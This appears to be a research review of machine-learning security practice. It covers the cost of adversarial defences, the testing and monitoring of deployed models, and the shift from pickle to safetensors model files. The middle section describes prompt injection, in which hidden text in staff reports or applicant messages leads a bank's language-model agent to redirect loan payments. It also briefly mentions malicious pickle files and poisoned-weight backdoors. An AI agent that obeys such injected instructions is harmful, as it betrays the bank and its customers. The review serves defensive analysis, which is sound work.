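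A 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector showed that the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the top teams to submit. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for models that detect network intruders. Outsiders can't see the gradients of such a model and aren't meant to query it, so most defences against gradient-based attacks would add a lot of overhead and achieve little. The paper shows that the argument is still current for some classifiers, but it's weak independent support because it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim about real attackers.

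The lack of recorded incidents is also weak evidence, because nobody Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove what real attackers do, and their evidence justifies leaving out only expensive defences against sophisticated attacks. Simple tricks still worked on the phishing detector, so developers need cheaper protections against them.

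### What a defence costs

Making a model robust can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Raff, Benaroch and Farris in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025). One reason is that the standard method trains the model on adversarial examples, and the program has to keep finding new ones as the model changes. A company that retrains every quarter needs this extra computation four times a year.

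Robust models also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, because they don't use weak correlations that help with prediction but are easy to exploit. Defences take staff and money too. The military contractor whom Mink and colleagues interviewed thought a company would need three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. That is one person's estimate, but even a much cheaper team would delay other work while learning about the attacks and building the defences.

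Researchers have rarely calculated these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the cost of labour.

Raff and colleagues offer a simple way to compare an ordinary model with a robust one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is wrong about attacks only as often as it is about other inputs. The error rates are then:

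- ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p
- robust model: 1 − A + z

The robust and ordinary models do equally well when z = pA, where z is the accuracy the robust model loses, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and A is the ordinary model's accuracy. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must lose less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy to be worthwhile, even if training it takes no extra resources.

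This assumes that all mistakes cost the same. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can cost far more than an ordinary error, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it. They still advise most companies against robust models and prefer cheaper measures, such as requiring a credit card to sign up or checking a random sample of predictions by hand.

That advice is plausible, but it depends heavily on their estimates of how likely each attack is. Their review of real-world cases also left out attacks carried out entirely by people, such as the one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, even though a company is most likely to face simple attacks of that sort.

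### An internal tool becomes a public agent

Suppose the bank with the loan model also uses a language model to summarise 100,000 reports a year that its own staff write. A loan officer reads each summary and decides on the loan. Once a year, a dishonest employee hides instructions in a report, and the bank loses $5,000 on a bad loan. These figures and the ones below are invented.

A defence that stops 80% of such attacks would cost $200,000 a year. Of this, $150,000 is for staff and computing time and $30,000 is for delays to other projects. The remaining $20,000 is for mistakes the defence causes in an extra 1% of summaries, at $20 per mistake.

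The bank then turns the model into a public agent. It reads 100,000 messages a year from applicants and can change the account the bank pays a loan into. One message in 1,000 contains an attack, and each successful attack still costs $5,000.

| | Internal tool | Public agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 1 | 100 |
| Expected loss without the defence | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Loss that the defence prevents | $4,000 | $400,000 |
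| Cost of the defence | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Net benefit of the defence | −$196,000 | $200,000 |

The defence is a waste of money for the internal tool but clearly worthwhile for the agent, which differs only in facing more attacks. The defence breaks even at 50 attacks a year, or one message in 2,000.

The result also depends on how well the defence works. If it stopped fewer than 40% of attacks, it wouldn't be worth the money even for the public agent. This is a serious possibility, since attackers have got past many published defences by adapting to them.

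The bank could instead have an employee confirm every change of account. If there are 10,000 changes a year and each check takes three minutes, that's 500 hours of work, or $25,000 at $50 an hour. If the checks catch 90% of the attacks, they prevent $450,000 of losses. The bank could then reasonably leave out the more expensive defence, but it would be negligent to have neither.

### Applications that read untrusted text

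The evidence that outsiders have little access comes mostly from classifiers and similar models built before 2024. Grosse and colleagues didn't send their 2023 questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Several reasons for leaving defences out are much weaker for applications built on language models.

An attacker can use prompt injection without a copy of the model or an account on the system. They only need to put text where the application will read it, such as in an email or on a web page. "Nobody outside can reach the data" is therefore false for an agent that reads messages from the public, and it may be false for an internal tool if employees use it to summarise incoming emails.

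Attackers prefer simple tactics, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, and that preference now makes an attack more likely because a hidden sentence takes almost no effort to write. Attackers also appear to be doing this already. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites Microsoft's security response team as saying that prompt injection through outside material is one of the most common techniques in real incidents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language-model applications. Neither claim comes with a count of incidents, but Apruzzese and colleagues found no comparable evidence for gradient-based attacks.

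The argument about cost still partly holds. A company that rents its language model usually can't retrain it to be robust, and researchers who tested individual protections against prompt injection found them brittle. Microsoft instead recommends several layers of protection, including isolating untrusted text and using fixed rules to block data from leaving the system. Raff and colleagues suggest something similar for classifiers. A developer can still reasonably build such an application without a robust model, but omitting all protection is much harder to justify.

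It's less clear whether the people who build these applications neglect the risk as much as earlier data scientists did. None of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed listed an agent among their projects, and Kakkad and colleagues surveyed only 12 professionals, too few to settle the question. Prompt injection is probably better known than earlier attacks on models, but tight deadlines and separate security teams are likely just as common.

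Only one of those 21 had tested a model against attacks. The others' models may have been safe because outsiders couldn't reach them, but the developers hadn't checked. They would have had little reason, then, to reconsider their defences if a colleague later connected one of these models to a public mailbox.

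## How often do teams test and monitor models for robustness?

A model can fail when its inputs change, even if no attacker can reach it, and most practitioners say they watch for this. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), and 77% said they monitored their systems in use. There is much less public evidence about testing before release. Even in medicine, where the US regulator publishes summaries of the devices it clears, most summaries don't show whether the developer tested the model at more than one hospital.

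### Testing for distribution shift

Suppose a hospital builds a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It randomly splits its 10,000 labelled images into 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. The model gets 1,900 of the test images right, an accuracy of 95%. When a second hospital tests the model on 2,000 of its own X-rays, the model gets only 1,600 right, or 80%, which is four times as many errors.

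The random split couldn't have revealed this, because the test images came from the same scanners, staff and mix of patients as the training images. Testing on more images from the home hospital would make the 95% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show how well the model works at the second hospital.

Adding a few outside images doesn't help much if the team reports only a single average. With 1,800 images from the home hospital and 200 from the second, the model would get 1,710 (95%) and 160 (80%) right, for an overall accuracy of 93.5%. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, therefore calls for results from each site as well as the pooled average.

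A team that wants to find such problems before release can proceed as follows:

1. Hold out a whole site or period. Before training, the team sets aside all the data from one hospital, or from the most recent year. All X-rays of the same patient go on the same side of the split, since the model might otherwise recognise the patient.
2. Compare error rates. The team fixes the model and its settings, runs it on the home test set and on the held-out data, and counts missed cases and false alarms separately. If it adjusts the model after seeing the results, it needs another unseen site for the final test.
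3. Test subgroups. The team calculates the same error rates by age, sex, type of scanner and anything else that might matter.
4. Corrupt the inputs. The team blurs, darkens or crops the test images by increasing amounts and records when the errors start to rise. This is cheap and needs no new patients, but it covers only the faults that somebody thought of.

Missed cases and false alarms need separate counts because the same fall in accuracy can have very different causes. Here are two ways in which the model could drop from 95% to 80%:

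| Per 1,000 patients | Home hospital | Second hospital, if more patients are ill | Second hospital, if the scanners differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have pneumonia | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Missed cases | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 80% | 80% |

If more patients are ill at the second hospital, the model is no worse there than at the home hospital. It misses half of all pneumonia cases at both, but so few patients at the home hospital have pneumonia that this barely lowers its accuracy. A model that always predicted "no pneumonia" would be 90% accurate there. The team should make the model more sensitive, and it could have found the problem using only the home hospital's data.

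If the scanners differ, the model has a new fault. For example, half of the second hospital's images might come from a portable scanner, with the model 65% accurate on those images and 95% accurate on the rest. Measuring accuracy separately for each type of scanner would show this, and the team could then train the model on portable images.

Small test sets make all these comparisons unreliable. In a test on 300 patients from the home hospital, about 30 would have pneumonia. If the model found 15 of them, the 95% interval for the share of cases it finds would run from 33% to 67%. A subgroup with a tenth of the patients would contain about three pneumonia cases.

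Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested models across three hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the models performed better on new images from the hospitals they were trained on than on images from elsewhere. The models could also identify which hospital system an image came from. If pneumonia is much more common at one hospital, a model can score well partly by recognising the hospital. Training on pooled data from several sites improved results for new patients from those sites, but not for patients from elsewhere.

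### Watching a model in use

Before staff use a model, a team can run it silently on live data, without showing them its predictions. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, recommends this silent phase once a model has passed tests on data from other places and periods. The phase shows whether the data arrive in time, how many alerts staff would receive and how accurate the model is on current patients.

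After release, the team can check inputs immediately. One common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|

F₀(x) is the share of training images with brightness x or less, and F₁(x) is the same share for new images. If 30% of training images but 55% of new ones fall at or below some brightness, D is at least 0.25, and the team should find out why.

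A change in brightness may be harmless, and a model can get worse while its inputs look the same, as the bank's loan model might in a recession. So the team also has to compare predictions with outcomes, such as the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirm. About 30 confirmed cases give a roughly 80% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80%. Noticing a fall from 95% to 93% takes about 1,000 cases, which could be months of work for a small hospital.

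Teams that install monitoring tools often have no good evidence that the tools would detect a real problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented an approach or a tool. Of those 78, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine tested the monitoring in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic publishing, including vendor claims.

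### The survey of 91 practitioners

Naveed and colleagues recruited 63 of the 91 survey participants through LinkedIn and X, mostly by direct message, and 28 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. The participants lived in 11 countries, with 35% in Pakistan, 23% in Australia and 20% in the United States. These figures add up to 78%, but the paper also gives the three countries' combined share as 85%. Two-thirds of the participants worked in teams of ten people or fewer.

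The 77% who monitored their systems included 47% who used automated tools, 19% who did it by hand, 9% who relied on feedback from users and 2% who combined these methods. Without the teams that relied only on user feedback, the share would be 68%.

Participants most often monitored model performance, response time, computing resource use, and drift (gradual change in the data). They monitored fairness, privacy and cost far less often. The survey doesn't show how many compared predictions with real outcomes, and a team that only checked response time could also have reported monitoring its models.

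About three-quarters of participants who monitored their models had encountered problems in live systems, compared with fewer than half of those who didn't. Monitoring probably reveals problems rather than causing them, and some teams may have started monitoring only after something went wrong. About 39% of participants said it took three days or longer to identify and fix a problem, during which the model might keep giving wrong answers.

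Only 34% of participants, about 31 people, answered the question about obstacles. The researchers sorted what they said into four themes:

- Extra work and cost (40%), including false alarms and the storage that monitoring data needs
- Difficult set-up (31%), such as choosing what to measure and when to raise an alert
- Trouble connecting monitoring tools to existing systems (21%)
- Missing or poor data (8%), including a lack of confirmed outcomes

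The last figure is surprisingly low, since measuring a model's accuracy requires confirmed outcomes. It may be low because many participants monitored response time and computing resources, which can be measured without them. Participants with generative AI systems often checked them by hand because they couldn't find suitable automated tools.

An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues cite, found that most models in production weren't monitored. Monitoring may have spread since then, but the two results could also both be true, because the earlier one is about models and the newer one is about people, who may monitor only some of their models.

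### How American hospitals check their models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, which avoids some of this ambiguity by asking each hospital what proportion of its models it checks. Between April and September 2024, 2,253 American hospitals replied, a response rate of 51%. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences between hospitals that replied and those that didn't. Seventy-one per cent of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records, for example to estimate which patients might soon need to be readmitted.

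The questionnaire asked whether hospitals had evaluated these models on data from their own hospital or health system, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. This is the test that the second hospital in the pneumonia example needed. The answers from the 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI were:

| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
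|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Very few hospitals said they did none of this. For monitoring, 97% answered either "yes" or "don't know." But the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anybody monitors the models, the hospital may have no reliable way of acting on a problem.

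Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that did so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives almost identical rates for both years, but it probably used the same survey, in which case it isn't independent confirmation.

These figures probably overstate how many separate evaluations took place. About three-quarters of the hospitals belonged to a multi-hospital system, and one evaluation at head office could count for every hospital in the group. The survey also didn't set a minimum standard, so a check on 50 patients counted as much as a year of careful comparison.

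Local checks matter because a widely used model can perform badly. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of American hospitals had installed. An evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

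### What developers of medical devices report

Medicine is the best field for auditing pre-release testing, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for most AI devices it allows on the market. About 96% of these devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Showing equivalence doesn't always require a new clinical study.

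In *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe their audit, first published in 2021, of the summaries for 130 AI medical devices from 2015 to 2020. Only four devices had a prospective study, in which researchers collect the test data while the device is in use. The other 126, including all 54 high-risk devices, had only retrospective studies, which use data collected earlier. The summaries for 59 devices didn't give the number of patients or images in the test, and the median among the rest was 300. Only 17 summaries reported separate results for groups such as men and women.

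For 93 of the 130 devices (72%), the summary didn't report a test at more than one site. Four of these summaries reported a test at a single site, and the other 89 didn't give the number of sites. The remaining 37 devices had a reported multi-site test.

The same team also measured how a change of hospital affects a model that detects collapsed lungs. They trained three versions, each on X-rays from a different American hospital, and tested every version at all three. Accuracy fell substantially when a version was tested at a hospital other than the one where it was trained. At the Boston hospital, they compared results for white and Black patients using AUC, the chance that a model scores a random ill patient higher than a random healthy one. The gap between the two groups was 0.024 for the version trained in Boston, but 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two.

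Later audits cover many more devices. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined all 903 devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices up to 2023. The rate of prospective testing depends heavily on whether devices with no stated study design stay in the denominator:

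| Devices audited | With a prospective study | Share of all devices | Share of those with a stated design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130, from 2015 to 2020 | 4 | 3% | 3% |
| 691, up to 2023 | 53 | 8% | 17% |
| 903, up to August 2024 | 53 | 6% | 22% |

The last two audits cover mostly the same devices, and both count 53 with a prospective study, although the later audit includes about 200 more devices. Either almost none of the newer devices had a prospective study, or the two teams classified some studies differently. Such disagreement is quite likely. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that people who read a sample of 78 such summaries agreed with each other about 91% of the time. Differences of a few percentage points between audits are therefore weak evidence of a trend.

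There is no equally direct update of the multi-site figure. In the audit of 691 devices, 127 summaries (18%) gave the locations of the test sites, with a median of four sites. At least three-quarters of these listed two or more sites, so at least 14% of all devices had a reported multi-site test. This is lower than the 28% that Wu and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that multi-site testing declined, because a summary can mention several sites without giving their locations.

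Reporting on who took part in the tests has improved from a very low level. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 devices authorised in 2024. The summaries gave the sex of the test patients for 43.5% of devices and their race or ethnicity for 15.5%, up from 3.6% for devices authorised between 1995 and 2023.

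A hospital that knows 40% of the test patients were women still needs separate results for each sex to tell whether the device works equally well for women. Windecker and colleagues found data by sex for only 145 of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, and data by age for only 117.

Only 28 of the 168 devices from 2024 had a change control plan, under which the FDA approves specified future updates to the model in advance. Without such a plan, a manufacturer may need a new review before it can retrain a model that has started to fail.

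Of 1,357 devices authorised up to December 2025, Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial and three (0.2%) to a trial that measured patient outcomes, such as deaths or serious illness. Most of the trials measured diagnostic accuracy or something similar.

The team found trials through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries and missed any study that a summary didn't link to a registration, so the 2.5% doesn't measure the share of devices that developers tested prospectively. Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 prospective studies among 903 devices. The finding about patient outcomes is more worrying, although a device can pass a sound robustness test even if nobody has measured whether patients live longer.

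All these audits are slightly out of date, because the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 authorisations by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

### When the summary doesn't mention a test

The summaries are short public documents, so a test they don't mention may still have been done. A company may, for example, have tested its device at ten hospitals and kept the results from competitors. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that the FDA also monitors devices in ways that aren't public, so a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean that its oversight is poor.

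This reply weakens an audit more when more summaries leave the question open. For clinical studies, it doesn't change the conclusion much. Of the 903 devices in the audit by Windecker and colleagues, 505 had a reported study, 218 had a summary stating that there was none, and 180 had no information. If the summaries are accurate, between 56% and 76% of the devices had a study, and at least 24% had none even if all 180 had an unreported one.

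Missing information matters much more for multi-site tests. Of the 130 devices in the audit, 37 were reported as tested at multiple sites and four at a single site, while the number of sites was unknown for the other 89. The true share tested at multiple sites could therefore be anywhere from 28% to 97%, so the audit does not show that 72% of the devices had no multi-site test.

The FDA could check how many of the 89 unclear devices were tested at multiple sites by comparing their public summaries with the confidential files that manufacturers submit. If it drew 50 of them at random and found multi-site tests in 30, the estimated share for all 130 devices would be about 69%, with a range of roughly 60% to 78%. If it found only two or three, most of the unclear devices probably had no multi-site test. The files would not include tests that a company ran but never submitted, so the FDA would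 also have to ask the manufacturers for test protocols and dated results.

For future devices, it would be simpler to require manufacturers to state on a standard form whether they tested the model at other sites, on later data and on subgroups, with "not done" as a permitted answer. In the meantime, a hospital can run the device on a few hundred of its own patients without using the output in their care. This will show whether the device works there, though not what testing the manufacturer did.

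## Have developers moved to safe model file formats?

Developers have mostly moved to safe file formats for new models. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, keeps each model's files in a repository, which works like a shared folder. In March 2025, 44.9% of all popular repositories contained a file in pickle, a format that can run hidden code when someone opens it. Among popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, the share was 9.3%. The real change is smaller than these figures suggest, because the first covers repositories of any age and the second covers only new ones.

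### How opening a model can run code

A developer must save a trained model to a file before anyone else can use it. Pickle is the built-in way to save objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding what the developer saved, and Python follows them one by one. Some instructions create numbers and lists, and others make Python find and run a function.

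Harmless models sometimes need to call functions while loading, because a complicated object may require a function from the library that created it. But whoever made the file chooses the functions. If the bank with the loan model downloads a pickle file from a stranger, the file could copy an engineer's passwords or give the stranger control of the computer. This would happen while the model loads, so the bank can't prevent it by testing the model's predictions afterwards. People have warned about the danger since 2011, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

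Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the file begins with a header that describes each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The file contains no instructions for the loading software to run.

The format protects only against code in the weight file. The weights could still contain a backdoor from poisoned training data. A safe weight file also doesn't help if the repository includes custom Python code that runs on loading. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with such code.

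### The first count, in March 2024

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, downloaded the 4,023 most popular repositories on Hugging Face and identified the format of each model file from its contents. They classed 13,466 of the 22,834 files (59%) as unsafe. Their results break down as follows:

| Format | Files | Share |
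|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | 9,368 | 41% |
| Pickle and formats based on it | 8,609 | 38% |
| NumPy | 2,357 | 10% |
| ONNX | 1,919 | 8% |
| H5 | 581 | 3% |

The 59% includes every format except safetensors, but those formats aren't equally dangerous. For example, the team's demonstration attack on ONNX files worked only if the victim took a further step after opening the file. The 38% figure is better for comparison with later studies of pickle.

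Both percentages are shares of files, and the average repository had almost six files. A repository with one pickle file and one safetensors copy of the same model adds one file to each format's count. The paper also gives a 2% margin of error, but that would require a random sample. These were the most downloaded repositories, so the results can't be extended to the roughly 550,000 others on the site at the time.

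### Old models with a new copy

In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) studied how developers of older models responded to safetensors. They selected 1,032 repositories that were older than the format and had been changed in 2024, then checked each one's history to see when safetensors files appeared.

Of the 418 changes that added safetensors files, 95.7% were accepted requests from a converter that Hugging Face provides. Anyone can give the converter the address of a public repository. It then makes a safetensors copy and sends the owner a request to add it, which the owner can accept or ignore. Afterwards, 394 repositories still had their old files. These were 98.7% of the repositories that had used the converter, which implies that about 399 of the 1,032 repositories (39%) had accepted a conversion.

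That 39% is probably too high for old repositories in general. Accepting a conversion counts as a change, so an otherwise abandoned repository entered the sample if its owner accepted one in 2024, but not if the owner ignored it.

Across the whole site, the converter had sent requests to 35,094 repositories. Owners had accepted 13.9% of the requests, and 83.5% were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. An open request doesn't necessarily mean the owner objected, because a stranger may have started the conversion and the owner may never have seen the request.

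Some owners objected. In the 27 requests that Casey and colleagues found with at least two comments from people, a common concern was whether the converted model still worked. Some developers reported corrupted files, models that crashed on loading, or worse results after conversion. These reports can't show how often conversion fails, since people are more likely to comment when something has gone wrong.

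### All popular repositories compared with new ones

Kellas and colleagues recorded which model file formats popular repositories used on ten dates from January 2023 to March 2025. On the last date, 16,661 repositories were popular, meaning they had at least 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 44.9% contained pickle and 21% had only pickle, so about 24% had pickle alongside another format. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27%, and they don't explain the difference.

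Users downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month, and those with both pickle and safetensors files 1.7 billion times a month. The second figure is a poor measure of danger because it doesn't show which of the two files a user's software opened.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, used almost the same popularity threshold but included only repositories created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026. They found pickle in 929 of 10,023 repositories (9.3%). They also looked beyond file names and found that 580 of the 10,125 files whose names suggested pickle did not need it. Kellas and colleagues relied on file names alone, so their figure may be slightly high.

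| Study | What it counted | Date | Share with pickle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli | Model files in the 4,023 most downloaded repositories | March 2024 | 38% |
| Kellas and colleagues | All repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads | March 2025 | 44.9% |
| Qin and colleagues | Repositories less than a year old with more than 1,000 monthly downloads | July 2025 to June 2026 | 9.3% |

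The 44.9% includes models from before safetensors existed and old repositories whose owners added a safetensors copy but kept the pickle file, as nearly all owners did. These repositories will count as containing pickle until somebody deletes the old file, even if every user has switched to the new one. Pickle use therefore did not necessarily fall by four-fifths in about a year.

The overall share of popular repositories containing pickle could fall slowly, even with a rate of 9.3% among new ones. As a rough estimate, if all 16,661 repositories stayed popular after March 2025 and none of them changed, about 7,480 would still contain pickle. Adding the 10,023 new repositories, 929 of them with pickle, would bring the total to about 8,410 out of 26,684, or 32%.

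The two studies do support the narrower conclusion that new popular models depend on pickle much less than older ones. Only 9.3% of the new repositories contain pickle, so at most 9.3% can be pickle-only, compared with at least 21% of all popular repositories in March 2025. Leftover pickle copies can't explain this gap, because a repository that also has a safetensors copy isn't pickle-only.

The timing of the change is less clear. Models published in 2024 may already have had a rate close to 10%, with older models raising the average. The mix of models may also have changed, since developers now release many of the best-known language models in safetensors.

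The 9.3% may overstate how many new models need pickle. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file of training settings. That file can also run code, but someone who only wants to use the model has no reason to open it.

This evidence leaves out the many models that few people download. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, so the 10,023 are well under 1% of the site. Estimates for the whole site contradict each other. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) puts safetensors at 6.6% of models released with weights. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) cites more than 700,000 models using safetensors, which would be about 39% of the 1.8 million on the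 site in mid-2025.

### Converters, defaults and warnings

Developers mostly adopted safetensors when it took little effort. The converter handled nearly all the work of switching older models to the format. For new models, the default settings of common software were probably the biggest factor. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that safetensors became the default format in 2023, and *CryptoTensors* (2025) lists built-in support in Transformers and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models. A developer who keeps the standard settings can now publish a safe file without knowing about the problem with pickle.

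Many of the data scientists Mink and colleagues interviewed said they would use this kind of protection, which comes ready-made in software they already had. The timing is also consistent with the new default having had an effect, because in the older repositories, most of the safetensors files that didn't come from the converter appeared after November 2023. But no study has compared similar developers with and without the default, so its effect remains an inference.

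Safetensors files also load faster, and one developer in the converter discussions wrote that speed mattered more than security. So although the spread of the format is good evidence that models have become safer to open, it is weak evidence that developers care more about security.

PyTorch, the main library for building models, changed a different default. Since 2022 it has had a restricted loader that opens pickle files but allows only functions on an approved list. Users originally had to switch it on. After warnings that began with version 2.4, the developers made it the default in test builds and then in version 2.6. The PyTorch team called this "an important security improvement measure", although it stopped some existing programs from working. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki pointed to a case at ByteDance in which an intern attacked the company's training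 runs, partly by putting malicious code into saved models.

PyTorch's new default protects people who open pickle files, whether or not the developer has converted the model. The share of repositories with pickle files therefore overstates the danger to users with a recent version of PyTorch. The protection isn't complete, since the loader had a flaw that could let a malicious file run code until PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0, according to the Linux distributor Debian.

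PyTorch may eventually save models in safetensors too. The safetensors project moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and Hugging Face says it is working with the PyTorch team to make this possible.

Hugging Face also scans uploaded files and shows warnings beside those that look risky. In March 2024, the scanner flagged 5,137 (60%) of the 8,609 pickle-based files that Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli found. These warnings give developers a reason to publish a safe copy, but nobody has measured how many did so because of them.

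### Models that can't easily switch

Safetensors stores a model's weights but, unlike pickle, can't store its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or the state of an unfinished training run. A developer who wants to pause training and resume later needs another file for the rest. Older software may also need pickle files, which is a good reason to keep the model in both formats.

The restricted loader can't open every pickle file either. Kellas and colleagues could analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of them (15.4%), the loader would reject at least one model because the model used a function that wasn't on the approved list. Many of these functions came from ordinary libraries such as NumPy. Users downloaded the 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

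If the same rate holds for all pickle-only repositories, about 3% of popular repositories (15.4% of 21%) had no copy in another format and were not fully compatible with the restricted loader. With the paper's higher count of pickle-only repositories, the share would be about 4%. Some of these models are very popular.

One is a model from flair, a text-processing library, that finds names of people and places in English text and has over a million downloads. The restricted loader rejects flair's models, so the library switches the loader off to keep them working. Someone who follows the model's instructions loses the protection without choosing to. Hugging Face's scanner flags the file as suspicious, but Kellas and colleagues had to read the file's operations and the library's code to establish that it was harmless.

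They built a loader, PickleBall, to reduce this problem. It analyzes a library's code in advance to determine which functions the library's models need. In a test on 252 harmless models, PickleBall opened 201 (79.8%) and PyTorch's restricted loader opened 157 (62.3%). Both loaders blocked all 84 malicious models. PyTorch's loader opened fewer harmless models than the 15.4% refusal rate would suggest because the team deliberately chose libraries that add their own components.

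### What false alarms cost

When a model has no safe copy and the restricted loader refuses it, users have to rely on scanners. PickleScan, a common scanner that Hugging Face uses, raises many false alarms. When Qin and colleagues ran it on 706 models that they had inspected by hand and found harmless, it flagged 177 (25%).

The 706 models weren't a random sample. They included 21 that Hugging Face had already labelled "unsafe", all of which PickleScan flagged. Without those, it flagged 156 of 685, or 23%, so including them barely changes the rate.

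The cost of these alarms depends on how rare malicious models are. In 2024, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli found 14 malicious files among 12,973, or about 11 in 10,000. Suppose a company scans 10,000 pickle models with the same rate, and the scanner catches every malicious one:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Harmless | 2,504 | 7,485 | 9,989 |
| All models | 2,515 | 7,485 | 10,000 |

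Only 11 of the 2,515 alarms, or 0.4%, would be real. If an engineer needed 15 minutes for each alarm, at $50 an hour, the checks would take about 629 hours and cost about $31,400, or roughly $2,900 for each malicious model found. A single stolen password could easily cost a bank more, so the checks might still be worth the money. But an engineer who has seen 200 false alarms in a row will probably stop checking carefully.

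The rate of malicious files is the least certain number in this calculation. Five of the 14 only opened a web page, listed files or printed a message, and may have been experiments. But Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year. With five times as many malicious models, about 2% of the alarms would be real.

Hugging Face's own labels are more selective. Of the 8,859 pickle files in the newer repositories that had a scan result, Hugging Face labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and only 21 "unsafe". All 21 were harmless, and most were adapted versions of YOLO, a family of object-detection models. The sample covered only popular repositories, and a malicious upload is unlikely to stay online long enough to reach 1,000 downloads a month, so these false alarms don't prove that the scanner is useless.

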